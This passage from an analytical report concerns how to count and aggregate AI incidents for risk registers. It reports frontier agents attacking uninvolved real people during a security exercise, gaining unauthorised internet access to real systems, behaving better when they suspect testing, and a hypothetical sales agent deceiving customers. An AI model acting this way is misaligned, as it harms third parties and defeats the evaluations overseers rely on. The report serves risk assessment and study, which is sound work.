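Two of the ten cases, both among the five escalations, also overlap when counted by database entry. Entry 968 in the AI Incident Database is part of the influence campaign case and is the only entry in the training data case.

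Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently, and that ten cases can't represent every kind of AI risk. They also chose the cases to probe difficult areas, so the share that escalated doesn't indicate how often real incidents would escalate. The test is better evidence of where such criteria fail than of how well they work overall.

### What one incident can show about a model

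An incident that harms nobody can still matter to an assessor because it may show how a model tends to behave. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a security exercise. The most serious conduct came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took hostile action against people who had no part in the exercise. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

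AISI's *Incident Report* treats all this as one incident, made up of 19 actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The count could therefore be 1, 10 or 19. It would fall below a severity threshold under any of those counts, since nobody died and nobody lost $1 billion.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case from just before the hostile action, in a simulation without internet access, and varied what the model knew. Even when they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unrelated to the exercise, Mythos 5 went ahead in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

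The researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final, most harmful step in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Two others attempted it in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. An assessor who had recorded the July conduct as "one incident, no harm" would therefore have badly underestimated the chance of a repeat.

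A tendency like this could become a common cause of failures, because every copy of the model has it. If the sales agent's developer found one deceptive conversation before release, it could replay the conversation a few hundred times with different products and customers. A deception rate of 1 in 10,000 would suggest a rare slip, while a rate of 1 in 5 would be a reason to add the shared-fault row to the register and give it a high beta factor.

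Such rates hold only for situations like those tested. The 60% comes from security exercises in which the model had already failed several times and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other settings, so the figure is not an estimate of how likely Mythos 5 would be to misbehave in an office.

Low rates can also mislead. Some of the newer models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and may have behaved better as a result. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it didn't go through with an attack, so it might go through with one where there are fewer obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real.

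The choice of denominator matters at least as much as how incidents are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. A later search began with 481 million transcripts and found four in all. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system, so dividing four by 481 million would understate the failure rate per opportunity. For a risk register, the useful figure is that rate multiplied by the number of opportunities the model will have after release.

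### Comparing counting rules

To count related harms consistently, an assessor needs rules that someone else could follow. The table compares five such rules. Three are published proposals, at least in part, and the other two are inferences from the problems described so far.

| Rule | Status | Data needed | Room for gaming | Cost of merging too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group by root cause | Published: Gomez and colleagues; already law for EU financial firms | Model version, logs and a finding about the cause | Define each cause narrowly, or stop investigating early | Two faults look like one, and engineers repair only one |
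| Fix a time window | Published in principle by Gomez and colleagues; the choice of 12 months below is an inference | Dates when each harm began and ended | Choose start dates that put related harms in different windows | Ordinary background harm adds up to a false alarm |
| Track which firms depend on each model | Published: Trout and colleagues, for insurers | A list of firms and the models they use | Give vague answers about suppliers | Every user of a popular model looks equally exposed |
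| Report people affected and total loss beside the incident count | Inference | Estimates from every firm, without duplicates | Use low estimates, or omit harms without a price | Small, because the separate count remains |
| Forbid splitting to avoid a threshold | Inference | Records of how and why the assessor drew the boundaries | Find an innocent reason for each split | Developers merge everything to be safe |

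Grouping incidents by root cause is the most informative approach, but the cause can be ambiguous even when investigators know a lot. Anthropic reports that its four incidents all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and that a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. If the misconfiguration is the cause, the four incidents belong together and AISI's is separate. But the misconfiguration only gave the models an opportunity to act against real targets. If the cause is a model's readiness to do so, the AISI case might belong with the Anthropic incident that also involved Mythos 5.

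An assessor could let an incident belong to more than one group. Engineers could then use the misconfiguration group to see which test to fix and the behaviour group to see which models to retrain. To avoid counting the same losses twice, she would have to add up harm only within each group.

Finding the cause also requires preserved evidence. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping both technical records, such as what an agent did and which permissions it had, and organisational records, such as who approved a change. They cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that grouped only the incidents its own software detected could therefore miss a large part of a pattern.

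The length of the window alone can determine whether the counted losses reach $1 billion. The sales agent costs customers $240 million a month, so a three-month window would contain at most $720 million, while a six-month window would contain the whole $1.2 billion. If the agent had cheated customers out of $80 million a month instead, even a 12-month window would contain only $960 million. A 12-month window that moves forward every month seems a reasonable starting point, because it matches the yearly probabilities in many registers and captures most campaigns that last a few months. It would not help with standing conditions, which are better suited to tolerance-based monitoring.

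Trout and colleagues want insurers to track how much of their business depends on frontier AI and to model the accumulation risk. They also suggest that aggregation clauses specify which factors make separate claims count as one. Before settling a major claim, they recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report, which would supply much of the evidence needed to group harms by root cause. These proposals are meant to protect insurers, but a regulator could ask developers for the same information.

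The easiest change is probably to report the number of people affected and the total loss beside the incident count, because assessors can do this without agreeing on what an incident is. An assessor who counts 400 incidents and another who counts one would both report 200,000 people affected and $1.2 billion lost. The main difficulty is getting accurate totals, because a customer who bought from two of the firms may be counted twice, and the firms may not know how many of their customers the agent deceived.

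Totals can also hide who was hurt. Gomez and colleagues point out that the same content can do very different harm to a child, or to someone with psychosis, and that existing severity scales don't account for this. An assessor could report the number of people in such groups separately instead of weighting them within one score.

Financial law offers a precedent for banning splitting. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. Prosecutors have to prove that this was the purpose. Intent would be hard to prove with a risk register, because an assessor can have an innocent reason for splitting a harm, as did the one who wrote 400 rows for 400 firms.

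A rule that ignored motive would be easier to enforce. A regulator could require developers to grade the harm both by firm and by cause, and to report the higher grade and the reason for it. A developer could still influence the result by defining the cause narrowly, but could no longer keep a case below the threshold just by listing firms separately.

Combining related harms would produce some false alarms. A careless developer might combine the sales agent's fraud with wrong delivery dates and bad advice about drug doses because all three came from one model, and the regulator would receive a single alarming total with no indication of what to fix. If the assessment also listed the separate rows, the regulator could see what the total contained and reject a grouping that made no sense.

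Under these rules, the register's combined entry for the sales agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shared element | One model version, used by 400 firms |
| Scenario | The model deceives customers at every firm for five months |
| Incidents | 400 by firm, 1 by cause |
| People affected | 200,000 |
| Total loss | $1.2 billion |
| Loss at one firm | $3 million |
| Yearly chance | 1 in 1,000 if β is 10%; 1 in 10,000 if β is 1%; 1 in 333 if β is 30% |

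No single organisation could fill in this entry today, because the firms hold the sales records. The developer could use its contracts to require the missing figures, such as how many customers each firm serves through the agent and how much a typical customer spends. Those figures would be enough for a rough estimate before release, which the firms could replace with data on actual complaints and refunds once the agent was in use.
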